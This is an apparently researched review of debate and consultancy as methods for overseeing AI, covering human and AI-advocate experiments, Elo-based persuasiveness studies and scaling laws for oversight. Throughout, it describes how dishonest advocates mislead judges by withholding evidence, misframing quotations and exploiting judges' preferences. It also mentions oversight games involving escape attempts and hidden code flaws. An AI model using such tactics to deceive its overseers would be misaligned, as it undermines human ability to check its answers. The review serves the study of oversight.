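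Whether the evaluator gains from letting the candidate choose depends on the distribution of the noise. Under a normal distribution, very high values are rare, so the highest of many draws tends to fall in a narrow range. The highest of 10 has a standard deviation 0.59 times that of a single draw, and the evaluator gains. Exponential noise has a thicker upper tail, so the highest of 10 draws has a standard deviation 1.24 times that of a single draw, and the evaluator loses.

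Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection always helps the evaluator if the logarithm of −log *F* curves downwards, where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the noise, and always harms them if it curves upwards. If it is a straight line, as it is for the Gumbel distribution, a larger *k* shifts the noise up by a constant and leaves its spread unchanged. As *k* grows without limit, an evaluator facing normal noise learns the candidate's ability exactly, while one facing exponential noise does not.

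In the passage model, by contrast, a wide enough search made the evidence worthless, because passages there differ only in which answer they favour. Three passages for a wrong answer look just like three for a right one. Real passages also differ in strength. The best passage for a wrong answer will often be weaker than the best passage for a right one, so a judge who knows how thoroughly the consultant searched can treat a weak best passage as a sign that the answer is wrong. Such a judge may do better to ask for the consultant's strongest passage than for a random one.

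In an earlier version of the paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) also consider evaluators who do not know *k*. Uncertainty about *k* tends to hurt the evaluator, although selected evidence can still be better than random evidence. Even an evaluator who does not suspect selection can gain from it if they start out strongly inclined to reject. In the table above, for example, the judge who requires three favourable passages rejects most right answers when the consultant can search only three passages, and becomes more accurate when the consultant can search five.

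### Do people allow for selection?

Experiments suggest that many people are not sceptical enough. In a laboratory game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. Receivers were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing, unless they had repeated feedback. The judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues had such feedback after every session, when they learned the correct answer, but dishonest human consultants still fooled them 40% of the time.

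Partial disclosure may also escape suspicion. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders with two attributes to disclose revealed more unfavourable information than senders with one. The senders with two expected that disclosing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other. Receivers did not become more suspicious, so they failed to infer that the undisclosed attribute was probably unfavourable. A judge may likewise not suspect that a consultant that volunteers one awkward passage has omitted a worse one.

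People also differ widely in how they handle selective evidence. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke in which most participants either ignored selection completely or corrected for it completely, with few in between. If half the judges in the passage model reported 93% and half reported 51%, their average would be 72%, which is far from what any of them reported. The paper also argues that clear reminders of selection should make people neglect it less. Telling judges that the consultant has an assigned answer is one such reminder.

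Scepticism makes judges more likely to reject the consultant's answer even when it is right. Judges rejected 26% of GPT-4's correct answers and accepted 13% of its wrong ones. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges were sure GPT-4 was dishonest once they caught it in a clumsy lie, but remained doubtful when it was honest and they found no lie. When a judge becomes more suspicious, both *h* and *w* fall, and accuracy improves only if *w* falls by more than *h*.

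### What an opponent adds

In a version of the passage model with two advocates, the second searches the same *n* passages and argues for the other answer. If each side can show only three passages and *n* is 20, both will nearly always find three that support their answer. A judge who was 93% confident after hearing one side returns to 50% after hearing both, so the opponent has removed a false impression but hasn't shown the judge which answer is right.

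If the two sides instead continue until one runs out of passages, the judge can pick the side that showed more, and toss a coin if they tie. This judge is right 84% of the time when the debaters can search five passages, 90% when they can search 10, and 97% when they can search 20. Over the same range, the accuracy of the consultant's judge in the table falls from 84% to 52%, as claims (b) and (c) predict. The debate's judge doesn't need to know how many passages there are. When there are 20, the losing side runs out after about six on average.

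An opponent can also correct misframing, which the model leaves out. If one debater presents Pashkov's line about disturbances as sincere, the other can point out whom he was talking to and quote the passage showing what he did next. The judge must still choose between two readings of the same words, but that is easier than noticing the second reading unaided.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine when competition between advocates can replace a decision-maker's scepticism. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts are relevant and what the advocate wants may need only one advocate. Competition is not generally enough to inform an unsophisticated decision-maker, but if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and sophistication. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary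 of the central condition, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some advocate wants it known. Debate meets this condition because one side always has the right answer to defend, whereas in consultancy the only advocate wants the truth known just half the time.

These results assume that advocates can verify what they disclose. Debaters can verify a quotation, but not an interpretation of it. Debaters also need access to the evidence that hurts their opponent. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), two opposed advocates each own evidence, and the reader averages whatever they disclose without correcting for selection. One advocate discloses only evidence above the reader's final estimate, and the other only evidence below it. Both therefore hide evidence that would hurt their own side, even with an opponent present. Hidden-story debates avoid this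 problem because both debaters read the same story, so either can quote what the other leaves out.

An opponent who cannot produce the missing evidence may still accuse the other side of hiding it. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, by Fluet and Lanzi, models a court in which two parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. The model also allows a cross-examiner to test the opponent and try to persuade the court that the opponent has withheld something relevant. Without suitable safeguards, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse. Debaters who share a text have less need for such accusations because they can quote the missing passage themselves.

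## What did the experiments with human debaters find?

The prediction about length and skill came from three experiments at New York University. Two experiments in 2022 found that debate did not help judges. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debates with no fixed end did help them. They also compared human advocates with GPT-4 and took the results as evidence that more skilled advocates make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

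### Debates of one and two turns

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue about QuALITY stories. Each question had one argument for the correct answer and one for a tempting wrong answer. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations, and neither responded to the other. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the arguments, the quotations and the whole story. In two comparison conditions, they saw either the story and the quotations without the arguments, or the story alone.

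Judges were more accurate when they were given quotations, but adding arguments did not improve their accuracy further. On about half the questions, the wrong answer had fooled people who skimmed the story, and careful readers had also rated it the best distractor. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. On the remaining questions, the wrong answer met only one of those two criteria. Quotations raised accuracy on these by about four or ten points, depending on which criterion was met, and adding arguments lowered it by three or five.

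Even the judges who saw no arguments saw quotations chosen by advocates on opposing sides. The advocates' commentary on those quotations did not help. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, some from the start and some after finding them too misleading. Judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them.

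Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needed rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also chose judges more carefully, keeping the better half of 32 candidates after a pilot, and allowed them five minutes per judgment. Judges could abstain, and at first the payments made this worthwhile only if they were less than 60% confident in their answer.

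Under those payments, judges who saw the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1% of the time. Those who also read the opening arguments were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%. Adding the counter-arguments barely changed these figures, which were then 72.2% and 20.7%. When the payments encouraged judges to abstain below 75% confidence, they made fewer mistakes, but again the arguments did not help. Excluding abstentions, the researchers found no significant effect of the arguments, the counter-arguments or the payments on accuracy.

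Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and both sides averaged above 7 out of 10. About 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for wrong answers, clearly responded to the argument they were attacking.

However, nobody had to defend a counter-argument. One question was about an alien ship that must deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, who were described as bounty hunters in the wrong answer. The writer defending the correct answer opened by pointing out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. In the second and last turn, the opposing writer still called the masters "likely bounty hunters from context clues". The debate ended there, so the honest side could not ask what those clues were.

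### The 2023 experiment

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people who served as both advocates and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Between February and August 2023 they completed 413 sessions, all with human judges and some with GPT-4 as the advocate.

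The rules were the same as in the Pashkov sessions, including the limit of 500 characters of quotation per round. The researchers used only questions that earlier readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely settle the question. They also let each person judge only one question per story, because a judge would have brought knowledge from the first session into a second.

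| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

Human debate gave the most accurate verdicts, at 84%, and took about two thirds as many rounds as human consultancy. That score is closer to the maximum than it looks, because some of the questions were faulty. In the story "Rx", for example, the two doctors specialise in medicine and surgery, but the judge had to choose between "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings of the questions to estimate that even a perfectly informed judge would score about 92.5%.

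In the last column of the table, only human debate has an average score above −1, which is what a judge would have scored by stopping at the start with 50% on each answer. In human consultancy, the penalty for four rounds lowered the score by about 0.20. Without it, judges would still have scored only about −1, despite picking the right answer 74% of the time. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and these judges made enough of them to cancel their gains elsewhere. Judges were overconfident in debates too. Those who finished a human debate at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

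Dishonest human consultants persuaded the judge 40% of the time. One reader of the paper found this surprisingly low, reasoning that a consultant who refused to answer questions would force the judge to guess and so win half the time. One of the researchers explained that the judge knows which answer the consultant has to defend. An honest consultant has every reason to give evidence for that answer, so the judge can tell that a silent one is dishonest.

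GPT-4 was much less convincing than humans when defending a wrong answer. Judges reached the right verdict in 87% of the sessions where it defended a wrong answer, compared with 74% where it defended the correct one. The participants shared ways of catching it, such as asking for a summary of the whole story, which could lead GPT-4 to reveal the correct answer.

GPT-4 was also poor at debating. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates, and judges rated it much lower than human debaters at answering its opponent. When two copies of GPT-4 debated the Pashkov question, both kept returning to the line about disturbances. The one defending the wrong answer claimed that the planted invoice supported its side. After seven rounds, the judge called the argument circular and ended the debate, giving the right answer a 65% probability.

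### How firm is the difference between debate and consultancy?

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time). In an online discussion soon after the paper appeared, a critic objected that the samples were small and that only one of the comparisons among the four settings had reached significance. The critic also questioned whether the researchers had corrected for testing several comparisons.

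One of the researchers replied that the team had expected skilled people to do better in debate than in consultancy, and had treated this as its main comparison from the outset. The researcher also wished for more data, but each human debate took about two hours of people's time. The researcher argued that the experiment was a hard test for debate, because the advocates' only advantage was having read a story that takes about half an hour to read, and a persistent judge can learn a lot by questioning a consultant.

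How much the missing correction matters depends on whether one accepts that this was the main comparison. If the human comparison was the only planned test, it needs no correction and is narrowly significant. But four settings allow six pairwise comparisons, and the simplest correction for all six would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, which the result would miss by a wide margin. Even if no correction is needed, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the accuracies and sample sizes, of about zero to 21 percentage points.

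The way the researchers collected the data casts some doubt on debate's advantage. They developed the consultancy baseline only in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates, and the participants changed in that time. When the group began regular feedback sessions, its members had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning to handle consultancies and GPT-4, so some of debate's advantage may come from practice. Michael and colleagues tested whether differences between judges could explain the result by using a statistical model that accounts for each judge's ability. The advantage of human debate remained, with p = 0.0487.

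Later evidence gives the finding some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

### Can length take the credit?

Michael and colleagues name three differences that might explain why they found a benefit when the 2022 studies had not:

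(1) Their debates had no fixed end, so debaters had to expect a reply to anything they said.

(2) The judge could ask questions and demand evidence.

(3) The information gap was wider, because the judge saw nothing of the story except what the debaters quoted.

The first difference corresponds to claim (a), but all three changed together, so its effect can't be isolated. A judge who can ask "who was he talking to?" may expose a misleading quotation even if the prospect of future rounds doesn't deter debaters from using one. The wider gap could also have had the same effect on the results, because judges in 2022 could search the story themselves, so they needed the debaters less and may have largely ignored them.

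The debaters and judges also differed between the studies. In 2022, freelance writers each wrote a single argument, whereas most of the 2023 debaters had competitive experience and had to sustain a case over several rounds. The 2023 judges also served as debaters, learned the right answer after every session and met to discuss their mistakes. Michael and colleagues warn that the accuracy figures from the different studies are not comparable.

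The studies also compared debate with different alternatives. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues asked whether two advocates are better than one, and did not test how judges would do with the quotations alone. Both findings could be true, because an opponent might help mainly by quoting passages the judge would not otherwise see, while the surrounding arguments add little.

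The comparison within the 2023 experiment does not isolate the effect of length either. Debate differed from consultancy in having an opponent, but both were open-ended, let judges ask questions, and hid the story from them. To test length, the researchers would have needed a group of debates that were identical except for a fixed and announced final round. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives one reason to doubt that length matters, since its judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two, although its debaters were AI models.

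### What went wrong in the sessions judges lost

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, allowing several labels per session. Their percentages correspond to 25 consultancies and 24 debates.

| Cause of error | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest side did not present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
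| Judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side appealed to a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Advocate did not answer the other side | 0% | 21% |

The most common problem in consultancy was that evidence stayed hidden, as Pashkov's invoice did, but some judges managed to extract it. In a session on the story "Muck Man", a dishonest consultant claimed that the main benefit of becoming a "changeling" was superhuman power, when the correct answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. The judge used the numbers marking each quotation's position in the text to find gaps, then asked for the missing words. The consultant filled some gaps and skipped others. In the eighth speech, the consultant supplied the words "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling", and the judge moved to 90% for the correct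 answer. Michael and colleagues call this success atypical. It also depended on the consultant quoting text close to the passage they wanted to hide.

The most common problem in debate was that the honest debater failed to use the available evidence. Michael and colleagues argue that better debaters would make this mistake less often, while better consultants would hide evidence more effectively. If so, the errors are some evidence for claims (b) and (c).

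The argument is weaker for debate than it first appears, because an analysis of wrong verdicts can only identify debates that a better honest debater would have won. Any that a better dishonest debater would have won are among the 130 that judges got right. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the dishonest side may have missed winning strategies. Finding them would require inventing new lies and guessing whether the judge would have believed them and whether the opponent could have refuted them.

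The inference is more direct for consultancy, because a dishonest consultant who hides evidence better should win more often. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* still cites this analysis to support the claim that obscured evidence causes many of the errors in human consultancy. But 52% of 25 errors is only 13 sessions, and the researchers who labelled the errors had also taken part in the experiment. Greater skill would also remove some consultancy errors, since in a fifth of them an honest consultant had left out important evidence.

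Stopping too soon is easier to correct. In a debate about the story "The Avenger", the judge read the two opening statements, gave the wrong answer a 70% probability and stopped, so the honest debater never got to reply. Six of the 24 debates that judges got wrong ended after one round, and two more ended just after the judge had changed sides. This suggests that some judges would have benefited from another round, but not how many, because judges also stop early when a question is easy, and the analysis does not report how many one-round debates ended in the right verdict.

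Longer debates and stricter treatment of lies do not always favour the right answer either. In a debate about "Stalemate in Space", the advocate for the correct answer lied about the plot. The opponent exposed the lie, and the judge held it against the advocate, putting 99% probability on the wrong answer after four rounds.

### Did skill help debate and harm consultancy?

Michael and colleagues base claims (b) and (c) mainly on the differences between GPT-4 and human advocates. Judge accuracy was higher with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters (84% against 78%) and lower with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants (74% against 80%). Both differences are in the predicted direction, but the samples are too small to distinguish them from chance. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies between samples, is about five points for debate and six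 for consultancy. In the statistical model that allows for judges' ability, the difference between human and GPT-4 debate has a p-value of 0.26. An experiment would need roughly 600 debates of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points.

Together, the two claims predict that debate's advantage over consultancy grows as advocates become more skilled. The advantage did rise, from minus two points with GPT-4 to plus ten with people, but the standard error of that 12-point change is about eight points, so it could also be due to chance.

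The evidence that human consultants deceive more successfully than GPT-4 is much stronger. If half the sessions in each setting had a dishonest consultant, the 27-point difference between them has a standard error of about nine points and is unlikely to be chance. But this is not enough to establish claim (c), and people were also more successful when arguing for right answers, which offset about half of the extra deception.

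Even a precise measurement of these differences would not show that skill caused them. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as human debaters did, and repeated itself far more often. Its honesty training may also have made it a worse liar, and Michael and colleagues add that better prompts might have made it a stronger advocate. Some of the methods judges used to trap GPT-4 would not have worked on a person.

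GPT-4's honesty training may have made it worse at defending wrong answers, which would have raised judge accuracy in both GPT-4 settings. The drop in accuracy from GPT-4 to human consultants would then overstate the effect of skill, while the rise from GPT-4 to human debaters would understate it. Isolating the effect of skill requires advocates of the same kind who differ in ability. Khan and colleagues came closer to this the following year by making AI advocates more persuasive.

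## How does accuracy change as AI advocates become more persuasive?

Khan and colleagues used AI models for every advocate, which let them vary persuasiveness while keeping the task and the rules the same. As in the 2023 experiment, the questions were about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Debates ran for three rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time. A debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words from the advocates.

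### Twenty debaters

Khan and colleagues built debaters from four base models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. They made some versions more persuasive with best-of-N, in which a preference model picks the most persuasive of N candidate arguments. Other versions used critique-and-refinement, in which a second model writes several criticisms of a draft, the preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft in response. Neither method changes the underlying model, unlike the training described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

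These combinations gave 20 debaters. Pairing every debater with every other would have taken 190 matches, so the researchers ran a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs debaters with similar records. Each debater played four matches, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

The choice of base model affected persuasiveness most, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most persuasive. Best-of-N worked better than critique-and-refinement or a combination of the two that used the same number of model calls. Drawing more than 16 arguments did not make GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive, but the version that drew 32 also sampled more randomly, which may have produced worse arguments.

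### From ratings to judge accuracy

The tournament gave each debater an Elo rating, a measure of skill developed for chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the expected win rate of the debater rated *E*₁ is

1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. With a 200-point lead, that rises to 76%, and with a 300-point lead, to 85%. The expected win rate depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so Khan and colleagues set the rating of plain Claude 2.1 to zero.

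They also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing right and wrong answers. When two copies of the same debater argue, the judge is correct whenever the copy with the right answer wins. The gap between the two ratings therefore predicts judge accuracy by the same formula. For example, a 300-point advantage for the right answer implies 85% accuracy.

The judge's accuracy depends on the gap between a debater's rating when arguing for right answers and its rating when arguing for wrong ones, not on its overall rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these ratings are 100 and 0, which makes the judge right 64% of the time. If best-of-N adds 150 points to both, the debater beats many more opponents, but the judge's accuracy stays the same. Accuracy rises to 76% only if the right-answer rating gains 100 points more than the wrong-answer rating. So if claim (b), that more skilled debaters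 raise accuracy, is true, the gap should widen as overall ratings rise.

### Opposite trends

Models were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues had copies of each debater argue against each other on a separate set of 400 questions, and judge accuracy rose strongly with the debater's rating. The same happened when the judge was a different model from the one that had selected the arguments, so the increase did not come only from exploiting one judge's preferences.

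With consultants, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as the consultant chose from more candidate arguments. The consultant won more often, but most of that gain came when its answer was wrong.

The table shows judge accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo advocates that chose the best of 16 arguments.

| Judge | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

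A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap between judging blind and reading the text, and consultancy closed about 13%.

The researchers selected 21 human judges from 30 people, partly for the quality of their explanations. The judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether they questioned the advocates themselves (p = 0.048) or read a finished transcript (p = 0.001). Asking questions did not make them more accurate in debates. For the debates they read as transcripts, discarding every verdict given with less than 75% confidence leaves 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

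But people judged only these highly persuasive advocates, so the human results show that debate beat consultancy at just one level of skill. All the evidence that accuracy changes with skill comes from AI judges. The 88% is not directly comparable to the 78% that human judges scored in 2023, when GPT-4 debated without any such selection, because the judges, questions and word limits all differed.

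The most common causes of human judges' mistakes were much the same as in 2023. In consultancy, the consultant hid evidence, and in debate, the honest debater made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations.

### The point that nobody measured

To show the decline in judge accuracy under consultancy, Khan and colleagues plotted accuracy against the consultant's win rate and fitted a line. Before fitting it, they added a point at 50% accuracy and a 100% win rate, which did not come from any consultant.

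The extra point is correct, since a consultant that always wins leaves the judge at chance. But that is true of any consultant, so the point is not evidence about the ones in the experiment. It can also produce a downward slope where the data have none. Suppose five consultants win 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75% of their sessions, and the judge is 60% accurate with each. Adding a point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy makes the best-fitting line fall by about 2.3 percentage points of accuracy for every 10-point rise in win rate.

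The finding does not depend entirely on this line, because a separate plot with no added point also shows accuracy falling as consultants choose from more arguments. The measured decline is therefore some evidence for claim (c), that more skilled consultants lower accuracy. The steepness of the line and its course beyond the most persuasive consultant tested are much weaker evidence.

### Why might selection help opposite sides?

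Khan and colleagues attribute the decline in judge accuracy under consultancy to RLHF, which had left the models good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones. Choosing among many arguments could therefore help more with wrong answers, where it let the consultant explore deceptive approaches.

The decline in accuracy may also be partly due to selection removing concessions. The models often conceded when they had a wrong answer to defend, even after the researchers revised the prompts to discourage it. A consultant that generates 16 arguments and keeps the most persuasive will discard most of its concessions, so it would win more often with wrong answers without becoming any better at deceiving. If so, part of the decline reflects these models' tendency to concede, and a consultant that never conceded would gain less from selection.

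Neither explanation accounts for the improvement in debate, because a debater with the wrong answer has the same handicap and the same chance to overcome it. The obvious difference is that a debater has an opponent, who also chooses among many arguments. Within each base model, the versions that used best-of-N or critique-and-refinement quoted more verified text on average. Weaker debaters more often invented or repeated quotations. If the evidence in a story mostly favours the right answer, more genuine quotations from both sides should favour it too.

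Another experiment by Khan and colleagues fits this account. Judges were least accurate when the advocates could write arguments but not quote, and most accurate when the advocates could only quote. Accuracy fell in between when the advocates could do both, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the wrong side more than the right one. In the 2022 experiments, too, quotations helped the judges but the arguments around them did not.

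The tournament's measure of persuasiveness may therefore partly reflect skill at finding real evidence. Other kinds of persuasiveness might not help the judge. For example, the AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so Khan and colleagues had to limit word counts to stop debaters from winning by length. They also judged every debate twice, swapping the answers' positions the second time, because the judges favoured certain positions. In a quarter of cases, GPT-4-Turbo reversed its verdict after the swap while remaining more than 98% confident.

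Some improvement at the lower end of the ratings is also unsurprising, because a debater that relies on invented quotations gives the judge little reliable evidence, which leaves accuracy close to the 48% that a model scores with no advocate. The trend among debaters that already quote well is more informative. Kenton and colleagues remark that the rise in this experiment looks weaker among the stronger debaters.

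### Tasks where nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the advocates could read a source text that the judge could not, as in the QuALITY experiments. In five others, the judge saw everything the advocates saw, and the questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, logic, graduate-level science and grade-school mathematics. The ninth used questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the advocate, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

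Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy on every kind of task. This extends one of Khan and colleagues' findings well beyond fiction, but assigned consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the advocate defends a wrong answer half the time. Debate did less well against a baseline with no advocate. When the judge could not see the text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate (p = 0.037) and Gemini Pro 1.0 did not gain significantly. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, both did worse with debate than without it.

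Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters: the four models above and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four arguments. On the tasks with a hidden text, debaters with higher Elo ratings made the judge more accurate, though the range was narrower and the trend less consistent than in the earlier experiment. On the tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and accuracy showed no clear trend. Every debater could defend right answers more easily than wrong ones, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill on the tasks with nothing hidden.

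The comparison between the two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5 is especially relevant because they have the same knowledge and reasoning ability. Choosing the best of four arguments raised the debater's rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. But choosing among four is a mild form of selection. The debater also compared its own arguments directly, whereas Khan and colleagues' earlier experiment used a preference model to score each argument separately.

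Kenton and colleagues calculated these ratings from opening arguments alone, so a debater's rating doesn't measure how well it can refute an opponent, the skill that is supposed to give the honest side its advantage. They also used the same consultant throughout, so their experiment tests claim (b) but not claim (c).

A later replication used only grade-school mathematics. The researchers generated wrong answers, with supporting proofs, for 100 questions. Seven models held single-turn debates before four different judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and not consistently better than having no advocate. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

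The rankings in this replication show that a stronger model can be less persuasive. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the group, last of the seven, and GPT-4o ranked its own arguments fifth. Judges also showed signs of favouring debaters from their own model family. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked itself first, and the smaller Llama 2 model ranked the larger one first. If a high rating mainly reflects a judge's taste in style, there is no reason to expect higher ratings to come with higher accuracy. The replication therefore shows that optimising for this judge-dependent kind of persuasiveness may not improve accuracy, but leaves open whether debaters who are better at mathematics would.

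Kenton and colleagues suggest that skill matters more on the hidden-text tasks because judges there depend on the debaters for information.

### When the debaters outgrow the judge

Persuasiveness depends on the judge, so it also helps to look at what happens as models become more capable in general. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. In its version of debate, the judge is the overseer and wins by choosing the right answer. Models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o acted as both judges and debaters in three-round debates, and each received a separate Elo rating for each role. The researchers compared these ratings with a rough measure of general ability, the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers.

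More capable models were better judges, but they did not win more often as debaters. The judge wins by being right, so accuracy stayed about the same whether the debaters were weak or strong. The main result came from a dataset of common misconceptions, and the pattern was similar on QuALITY and a logic dataset. On a fourth dataset, greater capability made little difference for either judges or debaters.

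This result supports claim (b) less than Khan and colleagues' result does, because accuracy did not rise with more capable debaters. It also counts against the fear that stronger debaters will lower accuracy. But each dataset has only 20 questions, so if a judge's true accuracy is 75%, the standard error for a single pairing is about 10 percentage points. Pooling many pairings reduces the error, but they all reuse the same few questions, so a modest trend in either direction could have gone undetected.

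Engels and colleagues then used their fitted lines to estimate the chance of success if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which, once trusted, supervised the next. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. They chose the number of steps that made this product largest. For a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for their other three games: the party game Mafia, hiding a flaw in computer code, and a simulated escape attempt.

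Success generally became less likely as the gap widened. Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The rates for the other games are much lower, but random play almost never succeeds in them, so these figures don't show that debate is much safer. The 51.7% is also an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart.

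### Evidence from newer models

Khan and colleagues found these opposite trends in models from 2023 and early 2024. Newer advocates may be better at defending wrong answers, and newer judges may be harder to mislead. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare debate with consultancy or with no advocate, but few vary the debaters' skill while keeping the judge the same.

With human judges, the comparison still favours debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing AI advocates. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Unlike the judges in the hidden-story experiments, they already had beliefs about the subject, so some had to change their minds for accuracy to rise. The experiment tested only one level of advocate skill, so it cannot show whether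 a more persuasive consultant would have lowered accuracy further.

Results with AI judges are less consistent. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this change was narrowly short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). Debate can therefore affect judges differently even when they start out almost equally accurate.

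Very weak judges may get little from an expert debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. Each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and the small model Gemma 3 4B, were right 19.6% of the time on their own and 49.2% after a debate. When the same two models wrote their cases independently, the judges scored 57.0%. They would have scored about 65% by always trusting the more accurate model.

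This is a poor result for adversarial exchange, though the set-up differs from the one in claim (b). The opponents were different models, so they were not equally able, and the researchers kept only questions on which the models disagreed. Debate also did relatively better with stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues varied persuasiveness only in their own cooperative procedure, in which the two models try to settle their disagreement, and it made little difference there.

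*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a more specific account of when a capable opponent helps. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. The judge was a weaker model that could see the whole problem. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy, which had no critic, and scored judges on a measure that weighted correct and incorrect solutions equally.

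Debate improved the judge's score for the three most capable of the five pairs of models. The gains were about 14 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated and Gemini 3 Flash judged, 16 points when Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged, and 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt, when a large Qwen3.5 model debated and a smaller one judged. The other two pairs showed no significant benefit.

Debate helped in critic-judge pairs where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In those pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. One of these judges checked independently in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16–31% with one.

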